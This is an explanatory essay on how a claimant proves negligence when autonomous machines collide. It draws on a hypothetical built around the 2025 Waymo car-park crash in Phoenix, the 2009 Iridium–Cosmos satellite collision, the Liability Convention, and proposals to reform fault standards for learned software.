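# Proving negligence when one autonomous system damages another

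## What a claimant must prove, and why two machines make it harder

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless party owed that care. Under negligence law, which covers most accidents in common-law countries such as the United States and England, whoever was at fault pays, and if nobody was, the victim usually bears the loss. Judges developed this rule for people and for companies acting through people. It is harder to apply when one autonomous system damages another and the movements of both were chosen by learned software, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than hand-written rules.

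In July 2025, for example, two empty driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, collided in a car park at Sky Harbor airport in Phoenix, Arizona. The fullest public account is *Report 30270-11424* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. At 1:27 pm, in clear weather, one Waymo reversed out of its stall and stopped, ready to pull forward and to the left. While it stood there, the Waymo in the next stall began to reverse out too. The stopped car then drove forward, and its front left corner hit the right side of the car still backing out. The speed was 5 mph. Both cars were driving themselves, and tow trucks took both away.

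The filing describes how the cars moved but does not explain why the stopped car moved off while its neighbour was backing across its path, or why the reversing car kept coming. The exact site is blacked out, though the points of contact match the airport video described in Teslarati's *Two driverless Waymo cars collide at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport* (2025). Waymo told Teslarati that it was still investigating the cause and hoped to have answers within days. Because both cars were Waymo's own, it had no one to sue or convince, whatever it found.

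In a variation on the Phoenix incident, company A owns the car that stopped and then drove forward (car A), and company B owns the car that was reversing (car B). The cars move exactly as they did in Phoenix, but each company now has a damaged car and someone else to blame for it.

A collision between two autonomous vehicles is plausible. At least six companies were running autonomous vehicles in Austin, Texas, according to Axios' *Assigning blame when robots drive*. *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a video from Austin in which a driverless Tesla swerves away from an oncoming Waymo, though the account came from a social media influencer and Waymo had not commented. By October 2026, pedestrians had filmed a three-way standoff between a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) points out that developers trained these cars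 to cope with erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

### The four elements

Company A wants B to pay for the bent front corner of A's machine. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, is mostly state law in the United States, but the basic elements of a negligence claim vary little between states. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four: duty, breach, injury and causation.

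Duty is rarely hard to establish in road cases. A motorist owes other road users reasonable care, and a court would probably readily extend that duty to a company that sends a driverless car into a shared car park. Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, which is the level of conduct the law requires. When a human driver backs out without looking, the breach is easy to describe, but it is much less obvious what company B's breach would be.

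Injury, or damage, means a loss that the law recognises, such as a bent front corner. Courts are more reluctant to compensate purely economic losses, so a third taxi firm that missed fares because its undamaged car was stuck behind the wreck would probably get nothing.

Causation has two parts. B's breach must be a but-for cause, meaning the harm would not have happened without it. The breach must also be a proximate cause, meaning its link to the harm is direct enough to justify making B pay. Typically, the harm must be one that B could reasonably have anticipated.

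The claimant must prove that all four elements are more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities in English law and the preponderance of the evidence in American law. Company A does not have to exclude every other explanation, but it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose A's expert can think of two reasons why car B kept reversing. Either Company B skipped a test that any careful company would have run, or a sensor picked up a freak reflection that no reasonable test would have caught. If the expert cannot say which is more likely, A loses, even though B did skip the test.

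Car A drove into car B's side, so car B's company also has a claim, and it carries the burden of proof on that claim. If both companies prove their case, a court will normally divide the loss according to each company's share of the blame. If neither does, each pays for its own repairs.

### Fault, strict liability and defect

Everything so far assumes a fault rule, under which a party pays only if its conduct, or that of people it answers for, was wrongful. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not anyone was careless, so A could ignore B's testing programme and show only that car B caused the damage. That would greatly help a pedestrian. It would help A less, because B could make the same claim about car A, and the dispute would then be about how much each car had contributed.

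Liability for a product defect, meaning a flaw in a product's design, manufacture or warnings, falls somewhere between the two. The claimant need not prove that the seller was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service, it must prove that the defendant was a commercial seller, that the defendant sold the product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury.

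Two of those requirements fit company B badly. A company that develops its own driving software and keeps the whole fleet for itself may never have sold anything. And if it keeps retraining and updating the software, there is no obvious moment of sale at which to judge it. A would have a better chance if B had bought its system from an outside developer, because A could then sue the developer as the seller. Even so, A may not have much less to prove than in a negligence claim, because many American courts decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer alternative, which is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care.

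English law gives A no easier alternative to proving negligence. Strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably applies to AI mainly where a maker has built it into a physical product, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). A car is a physical product, but the Act covers damage to property only where the property is for private use, and a robotaxi is a business asset. A claim between two fleet owners therefore depends on negligence, and if there was no fault, each bears its own loss.

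### The machine cannot be the defendant

If a human taxi driver had been driving car B, company A could have recovered from company B by proving that the driver was careless. Under *respondeat superior*, employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, so A would not have needed to examine how B trains or supervises its staff.

That route is closed when there is no driver. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, notes that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and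 liability* (2026) summarises it, a company can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, so it cannot be vicariously liable for what an AI does. The statement makes an exception for duties that a party cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely or an employer's duty to its workers. Neither example resembles a case where one fleet's machine damages another's in a car park.

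Arizona partly treats the machine as the driver. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, an engaged driving system counts as the driver for deciding whether the car obeyed traffic law. The ticket still goes to a person, because before a car may run without a human driver, somebody must file a written statement accepting that they may receive the citation if it breaks the rules. The provision concerns traffic law and does not settle who pays for damage to another vehicle.

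So company A has to find a person or company whose own conduct was careless. There may be several candidates:

- The developer, which designs, trains and updates the system, may have released a version without testing how it behaves when a neighbouring car backs out.
- The operator, which puts the system to use and is responsible for running it, may have sent cars into a car park too cramped for them.
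- The owner, where that is a different company, may have put off installing an update.
- Whoever maintains the cars may have left a sensor out of alignment.

In Waymo's case one company fills most of these roles, but other systems can involve many companies. The Law Commission counts seven stages in building and running an AI system, from collecting data to monitoring the system in use, and a separate firm may handle each. The Commission says it is currently unclear which of those firms owes a duty of care to a stranger the system might harm.

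The Taskforce is more optimistic. It thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm its AI caused by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. That may read too much into the remark, which Freshfields' summary places in the discussion of causation, as a reply to defendants who argue that the machine's own act broke the chain between the company and the harm. A claimant who defeats that argument must still prove that the company was careless.

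One of the Law Commission's examples shows why the distinction matters. A household robot, thoroughly tested and compliant with every standard, injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can tell why. The makers would probably fail if they argued that the accident was unforeseeable, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the exact mechanism need not be. Yet if they took all reasonable precautions, they did not breach any duty and are not liable in negligence. Company B is in the same position. Anyone can foresee that a robotaxi will someday bump another car in a car park, so proving foreseeability barely helps company A, whose difficulty is proving breach.

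The Commission adds that such a result is not necessarily a flaw in the law. Careful humans also cause accidents for which nobody pays. How much this matters depends on how often losses go uncompensated and who bears them, and two insured taxi fleets attract less sympathy than some other victims would.

### From sensor data to movement

With a human driver, breach often depends on what the driver saw and did. To find the equivalent for car A or car B, it helps to know how such a car turns sensor data into movement. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) outlines this process, but it was published some months after the Phoenix collision, so the software in those two cars may have differed. For car A in the car park, the sequence would run roughly as follows.

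1. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, record the surroundings over and over.
2. A neural network combines the three streams. It produces a list of objects (a car, two metres to the left, moving backwards) and also embeddings, long strings of numbers that carry information about the scene without naming any of it.
3. A slower model, which handles pictures and language together, looks out for rare situations. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear.
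4. Another network takes in the results, predicts what other road users will do next, and generates trajectories, which are possible paths for the car itself. A prediction that car B will stop would come from here, and so would a path forward and to the left.
5. A separate layer of software checks the trajectory. If it passes, the car follows it.

Engineers chose this arrangement, but they did not write the rules the car drives by. In hand-written software, someone could look for a line telling the car to wait if a vehicle is reversing within three metres, and if the line is missing, a programmer left it out. A neural network computes its output from a very large number of numerical weights, which are set by training. Waymo's driver practises in a simulator with rewards and penalties, and a large "teacher" model then passes its skill to a smaller "student" that can run on the car. Another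 model reviews real drives for poor behaviour, and the company turns what it finds into new training examples. If car A pulled out because it expected car B to stop, that expectation came from all the weights together, which every round of training had shifted a little, and not from any line of code.

Investigators can still learn something from the object list and the final check, which are there partly so that software and people can test them. A good log might show that car A had detected car B and predicted that it would stop. But the log would not show why the network made that prediction, which is what either side would most like to know when the question is whether better testing would have changed the prediction.

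Some systems do produce something that looks like a reason. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) lists "rationales" among the outputs of the picture-and-language model. The Law Commission warns that a model's explanation of how it reached an output comes from the same statistical process as the output and is not necessarily reliable. A driver's excuse may also be false, but a court can cross-examine the driver.

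Other companies keep fewer intermediate steps. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar, though this is a competitor's opinion. The design also matters to a claimant because a purely end-to-end system need not produce a readable list of objects. If car A has one design and car B the other, the two companies may bring very different kinds of records to court.

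### What the second machine adds

Unlike a crash between a robotaxi and a car with a person in it, the collision between A and B has no witness who can say what they saw and what they expected the other car to do. What each car did also depended on its prediction about the other. Perhaps car A's software predicted that car B would wait, as most human drivers would on seeing a car standing behind them, while car B's software predicted that car A would stay where it was. Each prediction might be sensible given how people drive, but the two together could produce a crash. It would then be hard to identify anything that either company did wrong on its own.

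The records of car B's behaviour belong to company B. The Law Commission expects that a claimant will usually need expensive expert evidence to show why an AI system acted as it did, and that trade secrets may prevent the expert from getting the necessary data. For a dent from a 5 mph collision, the expert could easily cost more than the repair.

The Taskforce accepts that opaque systems make causation harder to prove, but considers the difficulty no worse than those that courts already handle elsewhere. That view has some merit, since patients also sue doctors without knowing exactly what went wrong. But patients can often draw on studies of thousands of similar cases, while company A may have only a single collision in a car park to go on. B will point to its general record, which may be long. Waymo (2026), for example, reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. But an average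 over that distance is weak evidence about a single manoeuvre.

Company A can therefore draft about half of its claim. It can show damage and, very likely, a duty of care. It lacks a standard of care because it does not know whether to compare car B with a careful human driver, a rival's system, or the previous version of car B's own software. It also lacks evidence of what car B sensed and predicted in the seconds before contact. Even if Company A obtained both and proved that Company B had skipped a test it should have run, it would still have to prove causation by showing that the test would have exposed the problem, that Company B would have retrained the system in response, and that the retrained car would have stopped.

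## The 2009 satellite collision and the missing definition of fault

Company A's problem, proving carelessness when two driverless machines collide, predates robotaxis. On 10 February 2009, at 16:56 UTC, the communications satellite Iridium 33 went silent about 785 km above northern Siberia when it hit Cosmos 2251, a Russian military communications satellite that had been dead since about 1995. Iridium 33 was one of 66 working satellites in the phone network of Iridium, a private American company. Weeden, a former US Air Force orbital analyst, writes in *Billiards in space* that the two met almost at right angles with a combined speed of about 10 km per second. Radar soon picked up a cloud of debris along each orbit.

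Neither satellite used machine learning. Cosmos 2251 was defunct and drifting, and people on the ground steered Iridium 33, which, according to Weeden, had not noticeably changed course before the crash. The case matters here because a fault rule covered it, yet lawyers could not say what would have counted as fault, even without a neural network involved.

### A week of warnings

CelesTrak, a public source of orbital data, ran a free service called SOCRATES that listed, twice a day, the satellites predicted to pass within 5 km of each other over the following week. After the crash, the analyst T. S. Kelso checked the lists from the preceding week. All 14 included this pair and gave the same second for their closest approach, just before 16:56 (CelesTrak, *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision*, 2009).

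The predicted miss distance between the two satellites varied from 117 m on 6 February to 1,243 m a day later and 584 m in the last report, issued two hours before the collision. The pair's place in the overall ranking of close approaches moved from 1,611th to 11th within a day and ended at 152nd.

CelesTrak concludes that nobody could have picked out the collision in advance using the public data, which weakens the case that Iridium was careless not to act. A week of warnings ended in a forecast that the two satellites would pass 584 m apart, which looks damning in hindsight. But Iridium's fleet had between 1,007 and 1,095 close-approach forecasts a week, and Iridium 33 alone had 10 to 15. Among all of Iridium's close approaches, the one with Cosmos 2251 ranked 64th on average.

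Weeden explains that those data were so poor because they came from the less precise of the US military's two orbit catalogues. The public catalogue averaged out the forces that bend an orbit, such as air drag and the pull of the Moon, which is good enough for pointing a radar at a satellite but not for predicting a collision. The other catalogue calculated those forces at many points along the orbit and included an estimate of its own error, which is needed to calculate the probability of a collision. The public forecasts were shifting by a kilometre overnight, so a manoeuvre of a few hundred metres could have moved Iridium 33 into the path of Cosmos 2251 as easily as out of it.

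A better accusation is that Iridium should have asked for better data. According to *Collision Course* (Mejia-Kaiser, 2009), satellite operators could ask the Air Force to check a particular close approach against the accurate catalogue. Iridium had complained that the warnings it received were too unreliable to use, and it is unclear whether the company was still discussing them with the Air Force. Its spokeswoman said that Iridium had no information that a collision would occur, and was confident that the organisations monitoring space would have shared any they had.

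That confidence was probably misplaced. Each day the military screened a fixed list of satellites, starting with crewed spacecraft, followed by critical military and intelligence satellites. Weeden, who worked alongside the screeners, says a shortage of trained analysts was the main limit on adding more.

A claimant would also have to prove that asking would have made a difference. Mejia-Kaiser reports that Air Force data suggested a collision probability of about 1 in 10,000. The French space agency, which screened 15 satellites of its own, had 344 alerts above that level in 2008. It moved a satellite for only two of them, both with a probability above 1 in 100. Under that practice, a 1 in 10,000 warning would have prompted a closer look at Iridium 33 but probably no manoeuvre. New tracking might then have raised the estimated probability, but Kelso himself thought it unknown whether shared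 data would have made this encounter stand out. So breach was arguable at best, and but-for causation would have been a guess.

### Fault under the Liability Convention

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Liability Convention) applied to the collision. Governments negotiated it between 1963 and 1972, according to UNOOSA, the UN's space office. Under Article II, the State that launched an object is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so a victim need not prove fault. Under Article III, if the object damages another State's space object anywhere other than on the ground, the launching State is liable only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people it is responsible for.

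The split exists because a State with its own satellite in orbit has accepted the risks of being there, whereas a farmer under the flight path has not. *The Standard of Due Diligence in Operating a Space Object* (Aoki, 2013) recounts that during the negotiations the Soviet Union and Hungary wanted liability without fault in space as well, while France and Canada insisted on fault. The drafters chose fault, then agreed not to define it because they feared that arguing over a definition could delay the whole treaty.

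Aoki finds broad agreement across national legal systems that fault means falling below the behaviour required of a reasonable person in the circumstances, and the US government equated fault with negligence when the Senate considered the treaty. A claimant under Article III must therefore prove roughly what company A has to prove in the car park case. In 2009, however, there was no clear standard for how a reasonable satellite operator should behave. No binding rule required operators to check for close approaches, warn the other side or move, and there was little settled practice from which to infer one.

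Von der Dunk (2010), in *Too-Close Encounters of the Third Party Kind*, tried applying a dictionary definition to the collision to see who would lose. Most people's instinct is to blame Russia, because its satellite was out of control and had strayed across the path of a working one. But the legal dictionary that he consulted defines fault as an error of judgment or conduct, and he reasons that an error presupposes a choice between at least two courses, one of which would have avoided the harm. Nobody had been able to steer Cosmos 2251 for more than 13 years. Iridium confirmed that it could have moved its satellite if it had received a warning. On this reading the only party that could be at fault is the owner of the satellite that was exactly where it was supposed to be, and Russia could in theory demand compensation for a piece of junk. (Mejia-Kaiser would block that last step, since a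 dead satellite has no value and so has suffered no damage.)

Von der Dunk thinks this result is close to absurd, so he adds a second condition, that an operator has a real choice only if it knows there is a reason to move. If the Russian authorities had known of a substantial risk, they could at least have warned Iridium, and much of the fault would have been theirs for staying silent. Because they denied knowing, attention shifts to the United States, which had the most advanced tracking network in the world, and the blame falls again on the side whose satellite was working.

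The knowledge test is also awkward because the US military had the accurate data, while a private company had the ability to move the satellite. Mejia-Kaiser argues that this division would not have protected the United States, because the Convention binds States, and a launching State that knows of a danger can be liable even if its licensed operator is unaware of it.

A third way to find fault is to look further back, to when Russia, or the Soviet planners before it, launched a satellite with no arrangement for getting it out of a busy orbit when it died. Von der Dunk rejects this argument on the facts. No rule required an operator to save its last fuel for disposal when Cosmos 2251 was launched in 1993 or when it failed in 1995. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 only obliged States to try to avoid harmful contamination, and guidelines on clearing away old satellites came later and were voluntary.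 Also, no one outside Russia knows whether the satellite failed suddenly or its operators saw the failure coming.

He is probably right about Cosmos 2251, but the argument deserves more weight for later cases. A driver who leaves a car with failing brakes on a hill cannot steer it once it starts to roll, yet few people would say she never had a choice. Mejia-Kaiser expects the growing practice of removing satellites before they fail to become a standard of care, so an operator who ignores it would be negligent if the failed satellite later hits something. The same reasoning applies to learned software. A developer chooses the training data, the tests and the release date, even though it does not choose what the system does in the last second before a collision.

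### Why nobody made a claim

Iridium could not claim under the Convention because only States can. It would have had to persuade the US government to claim on its behalf, and the definition of "launching State" would have complicated that claim. The term covers a State that launches an object or procures its launch, and a State from whose territory or facility the object is launched. Iridium had bought its launch from the Russian space agency, and the satellite went up on a Proton rocket from Baikonur in Kazakhstan. Russia and Kazakhstan were therefore both launching States of the American satellite.

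Scholars disagree about whether the United States was also a launching State of Iridium 33. Some say it was, because an American company bought the launch and the Outer Space Treaty makes States responsible for what their companies do in space. Von der Dunk replies that the definition mentions only States, and that the United States had not registered the launch with the UN. If he is right, Russia could not have claimed compensation from the United States for Cosmos 2251, and the only launching States left to claim against would have been Kazakhstan and Russia itself. Otherwise, the claim would have been between two launching States of the same satellite, and the Convention is poorly suited to such claims because it was written mainly to protect those not involved in a launch.

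Both sides also had practical reasons to let the matter drop. Iridium had a spare satellite ready, and Russia had little interest in compensation for a defunct one. Both also had to consider the debris. By June 2012 the US tracking network had catalogued 598 pieces of Iridium 33 and 1,603 of Cosmos 2251, and some will stay in orbit for decades. If a piece destroys a French satellite, Article IV makes the two States involved in the 2009 collision jointly liable to France, depending on who was at fault in that collision. Any government that argued about fault in 2009 risked supplying evidence for a later claim against itself.

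Under Article IV(2), as reproduced on the Dutch government's legal site Overheid.nl, the two States share equally the compensation they owe to a third State if the extent of each one's fault cannot be established. Article III has no such rule for the two States' own losses, so a claimant that cannot prove fault gets nothing.

The deadline for a claim passed a year after the collision. By then Russia had blamed Iridium for failing to move, and Iridium had replied that it had no duty to avoid a collision even if it knew one was coming, according to The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later*. The article adds that conflicting information and a lack of tracking data left neither side with enough evidence to prove fault. Article III has never really been tested. Von der Dunk could find only one formal claim under the Convention, which Canada made after the Soviet satellite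 Cosmos 954 broke up over its territory in 1978. Fault was irrelevant to that claim because the damage was on the ground. Even so, Moscow paid the C$3 million as a goodwill gesture, in a settlement that did not mention the treaty.

The Convention does not stop anyone from suing in an ordinary court in a launching State. Aoki thinks a national court would be more willing than diplomats to judge an operator by national rules, such as the conditions in its licence. Such a case would be very much like company A against company B, and the satellite owner itself would have to prove carelessness.

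### When both satellites dodge

After the collision the US Air Force set up a programme that screened commercial operators' satellites daily, and Iridium joined. Mejia-Kaiser predicted that this would turn into a "duty to be informed". In the next collision, an operator might be deemed to have known whatever it could have learned from the programme. That would settle much of the argument about knowledge that troubled von der Dunk.

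The other half of his argument, the ability to move, has changed even more. In July 2026 SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that its Starlink satellites had made 207,152 manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the six months to the end of May. That is about one every 76 seconds, too many for anyone to have weighed each one by hand. The figure for the six months to November 2024 was 50,666, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). Some of the growth may come from greater caution, since SpaceX says it has made the trigger for these manoeuvres more sensitive.

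A Starlink satellite now moves when the estimated probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, with some additional rules based on distance. SpaceX gives the industry standard as 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times higher. People set this fixed threshold, so the trigger is not learned behaviour, whatever other software the satellites carry. The question that company A faces still arises, because the human decision was made long before the satellite moved.

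Neither number is an obvious standard of care. A trigger of 1 in 10,000 may be sensible for an operator with a single satellite, but it could be reckless for a fleet. An operator that ignores 10,000 encounters, each just under that level, should expect about one collision, and SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites. A court would still be unwise to hold a small operator to SpaceX's trigger, because each manoeuvre burns fuel and spoils other operators' forecasts of where the satellite will be.

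That last effect could lead two careful operators to cause a collision. Suppose satellite C is due to pass 100 m below satellite D, and both companies' software rates the encounter as too risky.

- C needs to climb anyway, because air drag has lowered its orbit. It climbs 600 m, expecting to pass 500 m above D.
- D climbs 500 m, expecting to pass 600 m above C.

Both end up 600 m above C's original height and collide. They would have missed by 100 m if neither had moved, and by at least 500 m if only one had. Each manoeuvre is therefore a but-for cause of the crash.

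Von der Dunk's two tests do not help here, because both operators had a choice and both knew about the danger. The choice test singled out Iridium in 2009 only because Cosmos 2251 was dead and could not maneuver. Fault in this case depends on what each company told the other before its satellite moved.

If D's company published its planned path and C's company published nothing, D's company has a decent case. Its software relied on the last available orbit for C, while C's software could have looked up D's plan and did not. D's company would still have to prove that its satellite would have stayed put if C's plan had been available, but its records should show how its software treats such plans. If both companies published and both satellites moved before either had processed the other's update, it is much harder to say that one company was more careless. The best remaining argument is that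 neither company should have designed its satellites to move without an agreement on which one gives way.

SpaceX says that when another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, the two companies usually agree to divide responsibility for moving according to the time left before the encounter. The other operator is responsible while the encounter is still far off, and SpaceX takes over close to the moment of nearest approach. A court could measure conduct against such an agreement, since a satellite that moved outside its own window would have broken a rule its operator had accepted. Outside these agreements, SpaceX says, other operators moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times in six months.

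Many encounters have no such rule. SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches in six months that fell within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). Only about half the operators of the manoeuvring satellites it encountered shared their flight paths. SpaceX also complains that some of the data it receives are physically implausible or understate the error. The company is not neutral, because it wants regulators to impose more reporting on its rivals. Still, if even half of those encounters were as it describes, the conditions for a double dodge are common.

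Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, argues that crossing a collision-probability threshold should start an assessment, because the probability is an estimate that depends on tracking quality and assumptions about the objects' size. The European Space Agency's teams, for example, begin preparing a manoeuvre at 1 in 10,000. If software moves the satellite whenever the threshold is exceeded, Oktenli writes, judgment has been "buried in code, configuration, and procurement choices" made months or years earlier. He wants the software to have less freedom to act when its data are old or the other satellite's intentions are unclear, and operators to record who has accepted responsibility for moving and until when. He does not want a person to approve every small correction, which could itself be dangerous at this scale.

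This is more useful to a claimant than a universal threshold. Company D could ask whether C's software was allowed to make a 600 m climb on stale data, and who decided that. Both questions are about human conduct and can be answered from documents, provided that C's company kept them.

### Proposals for change

In the 2009 collision, fault under Article III was too vague to apply, even though both satellites were simple enough to understand. Some lawyers think AI will make the article unworkable. Taylor Wessing's *AI in orbit* describes a "near-total erosion" of fault as a basis for liability in space, partly because even the people who build neural networks can't always explain their decisions. This opacity does make fault harder to prove, but *AI in orbit* exaggerates how well fault worked as a basis for liability before AI.

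Chatzipanagiotis (2020), in *Whose Fault Is It?*, argues that a satellite's autonomy does not change whose behaviour counts, since a person or company still owns and operates it and the State is responsible for them. To determine what they should have done, he would combine the Outer Space Treaty's duty to have "due regard" for other States' interests with voluntary guidelines, technical standards, and reasonable industry practice. He would look for fault in an AI system in factors such as the quality of its training data, how well its makers tested it with other components, whether they kept it updated, and whether a human could intervene. One of his examples is a collision-avoidance system that relies on a single source of orbital data.

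He also proposes that, at a minimum, there is fault if a reasonable human operating a conventional satellite would most likely have avoided the damage. This would cover a satellite that failed to respond to an obvious warning. But as he admits, the test is of little use for tasks beyond human ability, and managing a manoeuvre every 76 seconds is surely one of them. In the double dodge, a human controller with the same data might well have climbed too. Road cases raise the same problem of comparing machines with people, and have produced more material for solving it.

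His treatment of causation is less convincing. He thinks a claimant will often fail to show that the damage was a foreseeable result of the State's fault, because a launching State may be unable to foresee what a self-learning system will do. But the harm a careless operator must foresee is a collision, which everyone who flies satellites foresees. The Law Commission takes much the same view of its household robot. It is harder to show that more careful conduct would have changed the outcome, and that difficulty defeated any case against Iridium.

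Chatzipanagiotis rejects the simplest reform, extending Article II's absolute liability to collisions in space, because Article II is meant to protect people who take no part in space activity, and satellite operators do take part. He also considers any amendment of the treaties unrealistic, because States are reluctant even to discuss binding rules. The first reason is weaker, since absolute liability would have spared the owner of Iridium 33 from having to define fault, whatever the original purpose of Article II. It would help less in the double dodge, where each company would owe the other for its loss and they would again argue about shares.

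Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, proposes rewriting the Convention in three places. His main change to Article III would add standards of care that vary with a system's autonomy, with stricter requirements for a satellite under little human control than for one that a person can easily override. A court would then check whether the system's design, programming or operation fell short of the standards, and how well the system coped with unexpected conditions. This is his most promising idea because it addresses the gap that the drafters left on purpose. But the standards would also need to settle who gives way and what each satellite must announce. Otherwise, in the double dodge, both satellites could meet the highest standard for their level of autonomy and still collide.

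Li would also widen the definition of a launching State to include private companies and States that procure or control the AI. That would have made Iridium itself answerable in 2009, and it would end the odd result that a company's choice of rocket decides which government can be sued. But the Convention does not cover damage to a launching State's own nationals. Li points out that when a mission has several launching States, the liable State is already more likely to be the victim's own. Adding the AI supplier's State would make that overlap more common, so Li would have to rewrite the exclusion too.

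His third change concerns damage on the ground. Once there are accepted ways to certify AI for space, a State would be absolutely liable only if the system lacked proper certification. Otherwise, the victim would have to prove fault. Li defends this partly by arguing that information about space technology is now much easier to find. Yet he also says that AI decisions are hard to decipher, which makes fault difficult to prove. A person whose house was hit by a certified satellite would face that difficulty under his proposal, whereas the current rule does not require them to prove fault.

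An alternative is to rely less on the space treaties. *State Responsibility for AI-enabled Space Activities (2025)*, a book chapter, argues that general international law is better suited to AI, but relying on it could make a claim harder to win. Aoki explains that under customary law, a State is generally not responsible for cross-border damage if it has adopted and enforced appropriate rules for its companies. Under Article III, it is liable whenever the company it answers for was at fault, even if it supervised the company well.

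In 2010, von der Dunk called for binding duties to limit debris, so that a court could find fault by pointing to a broken rule. Chatzipanagiotis similarly hopes for space traffic rules and technical standards, even voluntary ones, and expects insurance to cover losses for which nobody can prove fault. For an operator who loses a satellite today, insurance is more dependable than such rules and standards.

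## Whose conduct is judged, and against what standard

To argue that company B was careless, company A can point to the choices B's staff made before the crash, when they designed, tested, released, monitored and updated the software. Or it can point to how car B moved in the last few seconds, when it kept reversing towards another car.

If B tested its software as well as anyone could but its car still made a bad move, A wins only if the court judges the driving itself. A loses if B skipped its tests but its car drove faultlessly, because the skipped tests did not cause the crash.

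A machine cannot be a defendant, so an ordinary negligence claim has to be about the staff's choices. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argues that courts should judge the machine's act instead, and he compares three crane accidents to show why. In the first, an operator misjudges the drop-off point and lowers a steel frame onto a passer-by, so the operator is negligent. In the second, a crane tips over in normal use, so its manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product. In the third, a crane run by a computer drops its frame in the wrong place. Abbott writes that American law treats the third accident like the second, although the computer was doing the operator's job and made the same mistake as the operator.

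Under one proposal, the court would ask whether the computer's act was careless, regardless of how well its makers had designed it, and the manufacturer would pay if it was. To avoid strict liability, the manufacturer would first have to prove that its system is safer than people on average. If Tesla predicted one death per 200 million miles, for example, and claimants showed one per 50 million, strict liability would apply again.

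Abbott intends this as relief for manufacturers. It would also help company A, because a rival fleet mostly can't rely on strict liability, and A would no longer need to ask how a careful company trains a neural network. But according to *Self-Driving Vehicles*, an advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, scholars are still debating a "reasonable computer driver" standard and no legislature has adopted one.

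### The company's choices

Judges can assess the company's choices with a formula that Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, set out in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in the harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner was careless to leave nobody aboard. Under Hand's formula, omitting a precaution is careless when its burden is less than the probability of an accident without it multiplied by the resulting loss.

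For a fleet, P × L becomes the number of crashes the precaution would prevent, multiplied by the cost of each. Suppose a $500,000 fix would have stopped company B's cars from reversing into their neighbours. If it would have prevented 40 crashes a year at $20,000 each, it would have saved $800,000, and B was unreasonable to omit it. If it would have prevented only 15, it would have saved $300,000, and B could reasonably omit it, even knowing that about 15 crashes would follow.

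Those answers assume that the fix lasts a year, perhaps because B then replaces the software. If it lasted two years, preventing 15 crashes a year would save $600,000, and omitting it would be careless after all. Fleet size matters too. An operator with a tenth as many cars might prevent only four crashes a year with the same fix, so it could skip it without being careless, even though its cars have the same flaw and cause the same dents. If both operators had bought the software from one developer, the developer would have to count the crashes of both fleets.

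The burden also includes any harm that the fix does. Retraining a neural network can shift all its weights, so fixing careless reversing may make the car worse at something else. If the fix prevents 40 crashes but causes 20 others of the same cost, the net saving is $400,000 and B was entitled to omit it. B's engineers could only know this by rerunning the old tests on the retrained software, and A will want to see whether they did.

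Company B would not have had such exact numbers in advance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, explain in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) why test mileage is a weak guide to rare accidents. If software causes one accident per million hours on average, a company that tests it for a million hours has roughly a 37% chance of seeing none. They also argue that any change to the planning software may introduce a new fault, so the count of test hours has to start again.

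Car-park bumps are much more common than deaths, though, and a company with a large fleet can count them with little effort, so monitoring is the most promising precaution for company A to ask about. If B never counted them, not knowing the rate is a weak defence, because a careful company would have found out.

Jurors seldom see the formula. American judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and English judges weigh similar factors without arithmetic. Under either approach, a court can judge a developer's choices, as the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* did in 2025. The formula makes the analysis more disciplined because company A has to name a precaution and estimate what it would have cost and prevented.

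### A careful human driver

If a court does judge the driving itself, the most familiar standard is a careful human driver. Such a driver in car B would have looked behind before continuing to reverse, and one in car A would have noticed the neighbour backing out and waited. Both companies probably fail this test because their cars made basic driving mistakes, and each can prove the other's mistake without its training records.

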